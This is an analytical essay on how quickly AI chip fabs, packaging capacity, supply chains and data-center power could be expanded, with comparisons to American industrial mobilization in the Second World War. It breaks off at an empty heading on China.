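TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. In 2023 the company blamed a lack of skilled workers for delays in installing equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan.

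A fab still needs a lot of work after its building is finished. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by January 2026, but volume production will start at least 18 months later. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC originally planned to start production in 2028 and moved the date forward because American customers wanted chips sooner. Very strong demand and plenty of money therefore sped up production by somewhere between a few months and a year and a half.

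TSMC's schedule in Tainan looks much faster. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that the fab announced in October is due to start production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. That would match Exyte's Taiwanese example. But TSMC may well have prepared the site before the announcement. It almost certainly did so for the fab it announced in April, which is due to start production within 14 months of its announcement.

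A company with several fabs under way can add capacity much faster than these times suggest. TSMC started volume production of 2-nanometer chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung at the end of 2025. TrendForce's figures imply that capacity for these chips grows roughly 2.5- to 3-fold during 2026. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, an automated summary of TSMC's October earnings call, says the company expects 2-nanometer capacity to more than double again in 2027.

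Those growth rates are comparable to wartime ones, but TSMC began building the first of these fabs in 2022, before the AI boom. The growth also starts from a very small base, since 2-nanometer chips brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A forecaster who applied these rates to a program starting today would be leaving out the years of construction that came before them, just as measuring the growth in aircraft production from Pearl Harbor leaves out the earlier buildup.

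### Why yield takes time

A fab with all its tools running can still produce mostly scrap. A tiny particle or a slightly misaligned layer can ruin a die, and the larger the die, the more likely it is to contain such a defect. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random:

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter.

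| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone die | Yield of an 8 cm² AI die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Designers can save many flawed AI dies by switching off the damaged part, so actual yields for AI chips are higher than this. Still, a fab that is good enough for phone chips may be nearly useless for the largest AI chips, which is one reason phone makers are often the first customers for a new process.

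Engineers find the causes of defects by changing a step and seeing what happens to the wafers. An experiment that depends on the finished wafer takes as long as the wafer takes to go through the fab, which is three months or more. Suppose defects start at 0.5 per square centimeter and each round of experiments removes 30% of those that remain. At three months per round, getting to 0.1 takes four to five rounds, or about 14 months. If a much larger budget paid for more experiments at once and each round removed 40%, getting there would take just over three rounds, or nine to ten months.

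In practice, engineers can shorten a round by inspecting wafers partway through, running only some of the steps, or sending priority wafers past the queues at each tool. They can't eliminate the round, because hundreds of steps have to happen in order. More tools let a fab process more wafers at once and shorten the queues, but the steps themselves take just as long.

Much of this learning happens before a fab opens. TSMC doesn't plan volume production of its next process, A14, until 2028, but by July 2026 it was getting yields of almost 90% on a memory test chip. A second fab can then copy the first one's settings. A TSMC executive said in October 2024 that yields at the first Arizona fab were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The Arizona fab was running a process TSMC had used for years, so its staff had far less to learn than they would have with a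 new process.

### Terafab

Musk has proposed a much faster and larger project. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Tesla and SpaceX would jointly run Terafab, starting with a smaller fab in Austin. It noted that Musk had no background in chip production and a history of over-promising on timelines. The eventual goal is a million wafers a month, according to KrASIA. That is about ten times the 2-nanometer capacity TrendForce expects TSMC to have at the end of this year.

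In August the project got a site in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) puts the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that the complex would make, package and test processors and memory on more than 100 million square feet. A week later, WOAI's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026) reported the groundbreaking.

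Jon Peddie Research reports that the Grimes County fab is scheduled to produce its first chips by late 2027 and reach volume production in 2028. The first date is about 16 months after the groundbreaking, less than half the time Exyte gives for an American fab, though Exyte's figure also includes permits and design. Terafab is expected to start with Intel's 14A process, which Intel has not yet brought into volume production. The fab could conceivably produce a few test chips by late 2027 if Intel's process is ready, but volume production in 2028 looks very unlikely.

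The $16.8 billion is also too little for the goal. Exyte puts a single large fab at over $20 billion. On the middle assumptions used earlier, making a million advanced wafers a month would take about 370 EUV machines, more than ASML will have sold from 2019 through 2026. Memory wafers need fewer exposures, but output on that scale is still far out of reach for the 2020s.

A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects Terafab to take five to ten years. Wei's public comment in June was "good luck", but by October TSMC was in talks with Musk about the project. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* reports that Wei said TSMC would have to manage the fab. TSMC's involvement would make the plan much more credible, but the company's engineers already have nearly 20 other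 fabs to open.

### War plants went up faster

The Detroit architect Albert Kahn had designed Ford's car factories, and his firm went on to design many of the largest American war plants, including Chrysler's tank arsenal, Willow Run and the Dodge engine plant in Chicago. Its teams drew the structure, wiring and plumbing at the same time, and contractors could start digging before the drawings were complete. When steel became scarce, the firm used reinforced concrete instead, most famously at the Dodge plant. Contractors finished some wartime buildings in about 30 days.

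A fab could not be built in 30 days. Its floor has to be stiff enough that vibration from passing trucks doesn't blur the circuit patterns, and it needs far more piping, air handling and water treatment than an engine plant. But even if the shell could be built in 30 days, that would save less than a year and a half of the three to five years the whole project takes.

The Dodge plant was built quickly, but its first engines came out around the beginning of 1944, about a year and a half after construction began in mid-1942. That is only a few months less than CSET's average for a fab. The engine, for the B-29 bomber, was new and troublesome, and the plant needed thousands of machine tools and workers who could use them. Chrysler's tank arsenal took about seven months to build its first tank, a much simpler product. In both eras, the difficulty of making the product seems to have affected the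 wait more than the time needed to construct the building.

### The fastest credible fab

Emergency powers would help most at the start of a fab project. A government could waive permits or approve them within weeks, which might save a year in the United States. It could pay for night shifts, bring in experienced crews from Taiwan, and order tools before anyone has chosen a site. It could also give a fab priority for scarce tools, though other fabs would then wait longer for theirs.

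Government orders are much less useful once the tools are installed, because wafers still take months to process and engineers need several rounds of results to find out what is wrong. The timetable below is a rough estimate for a company like TSMC that copies a process it already runs and has a suitable site, experienced builders, and tools ready when it needs them.

| Milestone | Months after the decision |
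|---|---|
| Site cleared, permits waived | 1 |
| First tools move in | 9 |
| First test wafers start | 14 |
| Process qualified | 20 |
| Full rate | 28–30 |

The first wafers would start six months sooner than in Exyte's Taiwanese example. The schedule then allows time for two full passes through the fab for qualification. If the company started some production wafers before qualification was complete, the first AI chips could go on sale about two years after the decision. Full output would take about two and a half years, compared with Wei's three to five.

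A fab in the United States seems likely to take six months to a year longer, because the country has fewer experienced crews. A company without a working process would need several more years in any country. On the fastest schedule, a fab approved in January 2027 would sell its first chips around the start of 2029 and reach full output in the middle of that year.

Constructing shells in advance could shorten the wait further. The building accounts for 20% to 40% of a fab's cost, by VerWey's figures, or $4 billion to $6 billion for a very large fab. A company with an empty shell and a finished cleanroom could start at month 9 of the timetable and sell chips about 15 months after the decision. A government that wanted this option would have to pay for buildings that might stand empty, and it would still need tools to put in them.

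## How deep the supply chains go

A fab also buys hundreds of chemicals, gases and replacement parts. Its finished dies need packaging materials from a different set of companies, and all of these suppliers have suppliers of their own.

A supply chain can be deep in three ways:

1. It can have many tiers, or levels of suppliers, between a raw material and the finished product. A chip designer may not even know the name of a company four tiers down.
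2. It can depend on inputs that very few firms know how to make.
3. It can depend on inputs that take years to replace if a source fails or runs out of capacity.

Part counts are a poor substitute for these measures. A B-25 bomber had about 165,000 parts, not counting rivets or the parts inside its engines and instruments. Many were brackets, ribs and panels that an ordinary metal shop could make from a drawing. Nvidia's B300 processor contains only about a hundred dies, most of them memory. But three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and one company makes the processor dies.

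### Aluminum

Aluminum was the aircraft industry's main material, and a B-17 bomber used about 10 tons of it. Miners dug bauxite, refineries turned it into alumina, smelters used large amounts of electricity to extract the metal, and mills shaped it into sheets, forgings and extrusions. For decades one company, Alcoa, had made all the new aluminum in the United States.

| Year | US primary aluminum (thousand metric tons) | Annual multiplier |
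|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 149 | – |
| 1940 | 187 | 1.3 |
| 1941 | 280 | 1.5 |
| 1942 | 473 | 1.7 |
| 1943 | 835 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 704 | 0.8 |

Both capacity and output more than quadrupled from 1940 to 1943. Growth sped up every year until 1943, while growth in aircraft production slowed. This was probably because many smelters ordered in 1941 opened only in 1942 and 1943.

*Timeline II The War Years*, a history of aluminum, reports that by February 1941 the government had admitted a severe shortage and wanted 423,000 tons a year. A few months later, Time's *More Aluminum* reported that the government would provide $250 million for new plants, which it would own but Alcoa and two other companies would run. Planners then expected a capacity of 700,000 tons by 1943, which Time said was probably still too little. Actual output in 1943 was about 920,000 short tons, more than twice the target of early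 1941.

Depending on a single producer delayed the expansion less than one might expect. The smelting process was more than 50 years old, so other companies could learn it, and new government dams could supply much of the electricity.

The total weight of military airframes produced still rose 28-fold from 1940 to 1943, while aluminum output rose only 4.5-fold. Airframes weighed about 6% as much as the country's new aluminum in 1940 and 36% as much in 1943. This comparison is rough, because airframes also contained steel and factories cut away a lot of metal as scrap, but it suggests that most of the growth in airframe production came from taking aluminum away from other users. AI chip makers have almost no advanced packaging or HBM left to take from other users.

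### Synthetic rubber

In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that supplied 97% of American rubber. The United States then built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. The polymer website PSLC lists the yearly output of GR-S, the main type.

| Year | GR-S (tons) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | – |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

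ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives 3,271 tons for 1942, probably because someone swapped two digits. That small difference would raise the first multiplier from 49 to 56, which is a good reason not to put much weight on that multiplier.

Chemists knew how to make GR-S by combining three parts of butadiene, a gas, with one part of styrene. Industry already made styrene, but butadiene was much harder to get. It had no other commercial use, so there were no existing plants to divert from less urgent work.

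In *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, Field (2026) disputes the common view that the US synthetic rubber program was a miracle. Planners had settled its basic design by November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, canceled it in February 1941 to avoid wasting money on expensive plants. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, construction had not begun on any butadiene plants. The first opened in April 1943.

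The choice of raw material caused further delay. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had designed the program, wanted to make butadiene from petroleum by a largely untested process. Plants that made it from alcohol were simpler and cheaper to build. Three large alcohol plants opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944 and produced less than theirs. By June 1944 the alcohol plants had made 76% of all the butadiene. Petroleum was cheaper in the long run, but the wartime program needed butadiene sooner than the petroleum plants could supply it.

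In September 1942, Roosevelt's Rubber Survey Committee recommended adding 140,000 long tons of yearly synthetic rubber capacity and told officials to stop changing the plans. It expected 400,000 long tons of GR-S, a type of synthetic rubber, in 1943, but the plants delivered less than half of that.

Synthetic rubber output was finally high in 1944, but factories could not use all of it. Nearly every product needed some natural rubber mixed in, and airplane tires could not contain any synthetic rubber. The stockpile of natural rubber fell from 634,000 long tons in April 1942 to 94,000 at the end of 1944, while unusable synthetic rubber piled up. The mixtures also took longer to process, so mixing mill capacity limited factories' total output from January to August 1944. Labor then ran short, followed in early 1945 by carbon black, a powder that strengthens tires.

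Field estimates that buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost about $2.2 billion. Field assumes that the price would have stayed near 20 cents a pound while the United States bought an extra 1.34 million long tons, more than it imported in 1941, its record year for rubber imports. Such large purchases might well have pushed up the price, but even at 40 cents a pound the stockpile would have been cheaper than the synthetic plants.

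### Outside makers and substitute materials

Wartime manufacturers often got around a shortage by subcontracting parts to outside shops, which worked from the buyer's drawings, or by licensing another company to make the whole product from the designer's plans. Douglas and Lockheed built Boeing's B-17 under license. Licensees needed continuing help from the designer. Chrysler, for example, had to work more than 6,000 changes into one aircraft engine while making it.

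The rubber program involved large-scale patent licensing. According to the U.S. Senate's *Synthetic Rubber* (1958), Standard Oil, which held rights to German rubber patents, proposed a jointly owned company in January 1940 but dropped the idea three months later, ostensibly because of antitrust law. Under the government program that eventually replaced this proposal, companies agreed on one recipe, shared their patents and ran the 51 government-owned plants.

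Chip makers can license a process too. GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, licensed Samsung's 14-nanometer process in 2014 and reached volume production about two years later. The company already had a large fab and experienced engineers, so a newcomer would take longer.

Manufacturers could also replace scarce materials. Toolmakers replaced much of the tungsten in cutting tools with molybdenum, and the Mint made pennies from steel in 1943 to save copper. The Manhattan Project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind electromagnets that would normally have used copper. These substitutions were easiest where the metal served a simple function, such as conducting electricity.

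Mines were harder to expand than smelters. *Strategic Materials in World War II* (Morgan 1983) reports that the government closed gold mines to push their workers into copper, lead and zinc, and that the Army sent drafted miners home. Copper mines still went from producing over a million tons in both 1942 and 1943 to less than 800,000 in 1945, because they ran short of skilled workers, machinery and prepared ore. The United States also imported more than 90% of its quartz crystal, which radios needed.

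### Packaging capacity

TSMC's CoWoS packaging was the scarcest stage of AI chip production in 2023, and its capacity has since grown at a wartime rate. The early figures below come from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, and those from 2025 on from *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. They are supplier and analyst estimates, since TSMC doesn't publish its monthly capacity.

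| Year | CoWoS wafers per month | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 1.9 |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9 |
| 2027 (planned) | 200,000, perhaps up to 260,000 | 1.5–2.0 |

Other estimates for 2026 are close. In March, Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000 wafers a month. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the bank Mizuho raised its estimate in the summer from 120,000 to 140,000.

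The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 differ more. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports a plan for 260,000 wafers a month by 2028. Optimists expect that level at the end of 2027. Capacity would double each year on the faster schedule but grow only 1.4-fold a year on the slower one. According to TrendForce, TSMC expects growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in total. If capacity reached 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, that growth would imply about 10,600 in 2022, which fits the figures for 2023.

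Packaging lines are quicker to add than fabs because they handle much larger features and need no EUV machines. Equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). A machine ordered in January 2027 would arrive between August and October at the earliest, and technicians would still have to install and test it. In July, builders were working around the clock on nearly all of TSMC's new plants, but TSMC had not yet divided its equipment orders among suppliers, who worried they could not deliver on time.

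TSMC can get little more output from its existing packaging lines by reducing waste. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026) puts the share of good packages above 98%.

Packages are also getting bigger, so growth in wafer capacity overstates growth in finished packages. Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, about 8.6 square centimeters. TrendForce reports that TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages and plans to introduce 14-reticle packages by 2028, each holding about 10 processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. By area alone, a wafer has room for 15 of the smaller packages or 6 of the larger. If every customer switched to the larger size, twice as many wafers would produce about a fifth fewer packages, though each would be much more powerful.

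### From the substrate to the quartz mine

In April 2026, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reported that the CoWoS shortage had spread to packaging equipment, substrates and materials. A substrate is the small, dense circuit board under the packaged chips. Its core is a sheet of resin reinforced with glass cloth, and its wiring runs between thin layers of insulating film. Ordinary glass expands enough when heated to bend a large package, so substrate makers need a low-expansion cloth. The supply of AI chips therefore depends on the substrate maker, which depends on the maker of the core sheet, which depends on the maker of the cloth.

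The table gives the main makers and rough times to add capacity, for companies that already know the process.

| Input | Main makers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Substrates | Ibiden and Shinko (Japan), Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB (Taiwan), AT&S (Austria) | 2–3 years |
| Insulating film for substrates | Ajinomoto (Japan) | About 2 years |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan), with smaller rivals in Taiwan and China | About 2 years |
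| EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) | 1–3 years |
| Purified neon, for older lithography lasers | Companies in China, South Korea and, before 2022, Ukraine | 1–2 years |
| High-purity quartz | Sibelco (Belgium) and The Quartz Corp (Norway), mostly from Spruce Pine, North Carolina | 2–4 years |

A new supplier also has to qualify its product. A slightly different photoresist can change the width of a circuit line, so a chip maker may test it for a year before using it in production. The quartz is even further removed from the finished chip. It lines the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon, so any impurities in it would get into the wafers.

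Recent disruptions have done less damage than one would expect from such concentrated supply. Two Ukrainian companies supplied roughly half the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion in 2022 shut them down. Prices soared, but chip makers used their stocks, recycled more gas and found other suppliers, apparently without a major stoppage. A hurricane halted both quartz producers in Spruce Pine in September 2024, but they resumed work within weeks.

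These cases are reassuring about a temporary loss of supply but less so about rapid growth. A stockpile can cover a few missing months, but tripling output takes three times as much material every month. Stockpiling also works better for neon and quartz than for photoresist, which usually expires within a year.

### The scarcest input

If no input can replace another, then

possible output = the smallest value of (supply of an input ÷ amount needed per chip).

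Suppose an industry has the supplies in the first column below, and a government then pays to triple everything except glass cloth.

| Input | Chips it allows now (million) | After the program (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| HBM | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Packaging | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Glass cloth | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Finished chips | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Output rises by 20%, and 60% of the expanded packaging capacity goes unused. The government would have had no obvious reason to worry about glass cloth beforehand, because packaging was limiting output and there was cloth to spare.

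This result assumes that nobody can adapt. If engineers redesign the substrate to use a quarter less cloth, the same supply is enough for 1.6 million chips. If AI chips were using only half of the world's cloth and their makers outbid everyone else for the rest, their supply doubles. With both changes, there is enough cloth for 3.2 million chips, and output triples after all. American rubber makers in 1944 had far less room to adapt, since they had already cut civilian use and could not make airplane tires without natural rubber.

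### New rivals

Modern suppliers have some advantages over those of 1940. Chip materials companies are larger and richer than most wartime subcontractors, and they already sell to the world's best fabs. High prices also attract competitors. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Taiwan's ASE and UMC and America's Amkor are speeding up their expansion of CoWoS-type packaging. ASE and Amkor had packaged simpler chips for decades, while UMC is mainly a chip maker. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate.

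In June TrendForce reported estimates that outside companies would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 on top of TSMC's own capacity, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. TSMC has also raised its plans quickly. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES expected it to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about a third less than the current estimate.

The shortage has nevertheless lasted, because demand keeps rising too. The June report forecast that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from 20% to 10% by the end of the year. In July TSMC still called its capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed this (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). That increase would be much smaller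 than the 4.5-fold rise in memory prices, which suggests that packaging is now an easier problem than memory, although TSMC may also be holding prices down to keep its customers.

New suppliers are slower to appear for materials further down the supply chain. A company that wants to make low-expansion glass cloth needs special furnaces and years of practice, and the market is small and could shrink before the furnaces pay off. But the cloth costs very little compared with a processor that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so chip designers could pay many times the usual price for it, or finance a supplier's new furnace, without making their chips much more expensive. A government preparing for a surge could finance extra capacity for several obscure materials for less than the cost of one large fab, but it would have to order that capacity about two years before the fabs needed it.

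## Data centers and electric power

AI chips cannot run without a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity. The building usually takes less time to construct than a fab, but the power supply often delays the rest of the project.

A data center's IT power is the power its computing hardware needs. Its facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, which usually add another 20% to 40%.

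### From cleared land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table draws on its *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, built the two Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee. The Abilene site in Texas belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's data center program.

| Site | Work began | First large cluster running | Months | Later IT power |
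|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | September 2024, 139 MW | 4 | 340 MW in July 2025 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025, 239 MW | 8 | 946 MW in June 2026 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025, 103 MW | 16 | 824 MW in November 2026 (estimate) |

By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, the most of any known AI data center. Abilene is a better guide to what a strong builder can do on empty land. Berg and Ho note that people in the industry usually consider 16 months very impressive for a project like Colossus 1.

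A data center still needs months of work after its shell is finished. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a completed roof to first operation, to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power for the large American sites it tracked in 2025. Some of those times were projections, and several proved optimistic. Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW during 2026, and by its later estimates three have. Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months instead of the projected 12, and Abilene reached 1 GW around November instead of July. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta still appear to be short of 1 GW, though Epoch AI stopped counting some of Prometheus's buildings, according to its *Changelog*.

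Larger data centers are coming. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach about 2,260 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

### What the fastest builders borrowed

xAI saved time at Colossus 1 by using a former Electrolux factory. It also didn't wait for the grid. According to Cleanview, which tracks power projects, mobile generators arrived in June 2024, about two months after work began. Grid power and 168 large Tesla batteries came later.

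At Colossus 2, xAI again started with an existing building. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the company bought a former Duke Energy power plant about six miles away in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for a year without a permit. The Abilene site also already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which was enough for the first two buildings. The developer added ten gas turbines.

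Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, cites an analysis that found spikes of nitrogen dioxide in Memphis neighborhoods after the turbines arrived. Nitrogen dioxide can aggravate respiratory disease.

Other companies can copy xAI only to a limited extent. Its rental contracts cover about 1,140 MW of turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, two-thirds of that company's order book, so a second buyer in the same hurry would have had only the remaining third to rent. Colossus is good evidence of how fast one rich, impatient buyer can move, but weaker evidence for the industry as a whole.

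### American power, 1939 to 1945

The United States won the production race of the Second World War with only a small increase in generating capacity. The table gives approximate official totals for utilities and for factories that generated their own electricity. The last column is output divided by what the plants would have produced at full capacity all year.

| Year | Capacity (GW) | Output (billion kWh) | Average use of capacity |
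|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 49.4 | 161 | 37% |
| 1940 | 51.0 | 180 | 40% |
| 1941 | 54.0 | 208 | 44% |
| 1942 | 57.2 | 233 | 46% |
| 1943 | 60.5 | 267 | 50% |
| 1944 | 62.1 | 280 | 51% |
| 1945 | 62.9 | 271 | 49% |

From 1939 to 1944, electricity output rose 73% but generating capacity rose only 26%. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 60% of the growth in output came from running plants for more hours. Plants had begun running longer before the war. In 1939, output rose 12% and capacity about 3%, according to a press summary of a Federal Power Commission report, *1939 a Record Breaking Year in Electricity*.

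Electricity output grew by an average of 11.6% a year from 1939 to 1944, no faster than the roughly 12% a year from 1901 to 1932. It also grew slowly compared with factory output. Over the same five years, industrial output as a whole grew 2.2-fold, while utility output, including gas, grew 1.6-fold (Carter, *Index of industrial production-all utilities*).

Utilities had spare capacity because they had built plants in the 1920s for growth that the Depression then prevented. At the end of 1941 they still had a reserve of more than 9 GW. Extra factory shifts let them sell far more electricity without building much. A factory that draws 10 MW uses 80 MWh a day on one eight-hour shift and 240 MWh on three, but the grid never has to supply it with more than 10 MW.

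Utilities also linked their networks into power pools. When one region had a dry river or a broken generator, another could send power, so each needed a smaller reserve of its own.

Federal dams supplied much of the new capacity, and the government had begun the most famous ones years before the war. Work on Bonneville and Grand Coulee, both on the Columbia River, started in 1933, and they first delivered power in 1938 and 1941, respectively. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power agency created in 1933, had 12 hydroelectric projects and a steam plant under way in early 1942, with 28,000 workers, according to TVA's *The 1940s*. It finished its fastest, Douglas Dam, in about a year, partly by reusing another dam's design. TVA sold 6 billion kWh in 1942, more than two-thirds of it for war production, including aluminum.

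*Electrical Power*, a short web history, reports that the United States never had to ration electricity during the war. Civilians faced only milder limits, such as year-round daylight saving time from February 1942 and a government ban on most advertising and display lighting in early 1945 to save coal.

### Copper for generators or for weapons

In 1941 utilities planned to add 3.1 GW of capacity but added about 2.5 GW. They were short of materials and labor, and turbine makers were busy with other orders, such as propulsion turbines for warships.

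Power plants then lost much of their priority for materials. Generators, transformers and cables needed copper, as did cartridge cases and shells, and the 1943 program already called for far more copper than the country expected to have. A power plant started in late 1942 would use its copper and steel at once but might generate no power until 1944 or 1945, when the war might be over. The War Production Board therefore stopped or postponed many projects, including two TVA dams. Annual additions to national generating capacity fell from about 3.3 GW in 1943 to 0.8 GW in 1945.

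The gamble of sacrificing power plants to make more weapons worked because the grid had spare capacity and most weapons factories used modest amounts of electricity relative to the value of what they made. AI chips need electricity for as long as they run, so a government could not make the same trade to get more of them.

US power plants generate roughly 4,400 billion kWh a year, so growth at the wartime rate of 11.6% would add about 510 billion kWh each year, or 58 GW of steady output. Most of the wartime growth, however, came from running plants for more hours. US capacity is now in use a little under 40% of the time on average, as it was in 1939, but much of it is wind and solar, which can't run longer on demand.

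### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

AI data centers had about 30 GW of power capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Ostrovsky estimates that AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, but that data center power needs have been doubling every year and AI data centers in the United States could need 100 GW by 2030. BloombergNEF expects data centers of all kinds to use about 12% of US power in 2030, according to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026). Data centers draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so 100 GW would mean average use of 60 to 80 GW, which is close to the 65 to 70 GW that 12% of American electricity might be in 2030.

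Developers in the country added roughly 50 GW of electric capacity in 2025 and planned more than 80 GW for 2026. Most of it is solar and batteries, and only about 6 GW of the 2026 plans was gas. Data centers run day and night, so a gigawatt of gas is more useful to them than a gigawatt of solar.

Buyers face very long waits for gas turbines. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in the middle of 2026, up from 100 GW a quarter earlier, and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The backlog would take nearly six years to fill at about 20 GW a year, the rate the company had planned to reach in 2026. Siemens Energy had a backlog of close to 70 GW, with lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

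Turbine makers have been cautious about expanding for the same reason as toolmakers in 1940. American utilities ordered huge numbers of turbines around 2000, and then orders collapsed. The makers are expanding now, though, and buyers can also turn to new rivals, which they cannot do for EUV machines. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), and Cleanview lists an xAI order for 1.9 GW of turbines from South Korea's Doosan.

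Transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site, are also scarce. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute NYU DRI, puts the wait at four to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. Over four years, that is about 11% a year, roughly as fast as American electricity output grew during the war and far slower than AI is growing.

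A data center that wants grid power must also wait for a connection. The utility studies whether its plants and lines can serve the new load at the hour of highest demand each year. If they can't, it must first build new lines or substations. Many developers apply in several places at once, which lengthens the queues and makes it hard to know how much demand is real. The Council on Foreign Relations describes waits of up to a decade for some new infrastructure.

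NYU DRI also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned in the United States for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. But a delay can be short. Abilene's last two buildings, for example, were delayed by four months.

### Generating on site and using spare hours

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection generate their own electricity with small gas turbines (some derived from jet engines), piston engines and fuel cells. These often use more fuel per kilowatt-hour than a large gas plant, but they arrive sooner and can be installed in batches.

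AI companies can afford to build gas-fired plants for their data centers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a data center with a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for hardware. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 GW of gas-fired capacity costs about $8 billion. Even at three times that price, a plant would add less than a tenth to the cost of the data center it serves, far less than the cost of leaving the hardware idle for a year.

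On-site power has technical problems, though. An AI data center's demand can swing widely within seconds as thousands of chips start and stop together, which strains small generators. Batteries can absorb these swings and carry a site through a short peak, but they run down after a few hours, so they can't replace a power plant. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that satellite tracking shows many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage.

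The largest source of quick power may be plants that already exist. A grid has to be big enough for its busiest hours, typically on a few very hot or very cold days, and has capacity to spare the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could free 76 GW for data centers if they partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Duke University estimate that roughly 100 GW could be available without new power supply or delivery upgrades.

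For a 1 GW data center running at full power, 0.25% of a year is about 22 hours of complete shutdown, or 44 hours at half power. If its $44 billion of equipment lasts five years, the lost computing time is worth around $22 million a year, far less than the value of opening a year earlier, so it probably doesn't prevent such deals. Utilities have to trust that a data center will cut its load when asked, and its customers have to accept the interruption or the operator has to move their work elsewhere. A national total also doesn't show whether the lines at a given site have spare capacity.

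Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Still, it is the closest modern equivalent of what utilities did in the 1940s, when they got most of their extra electricity by running existing plants for more hours.

### China

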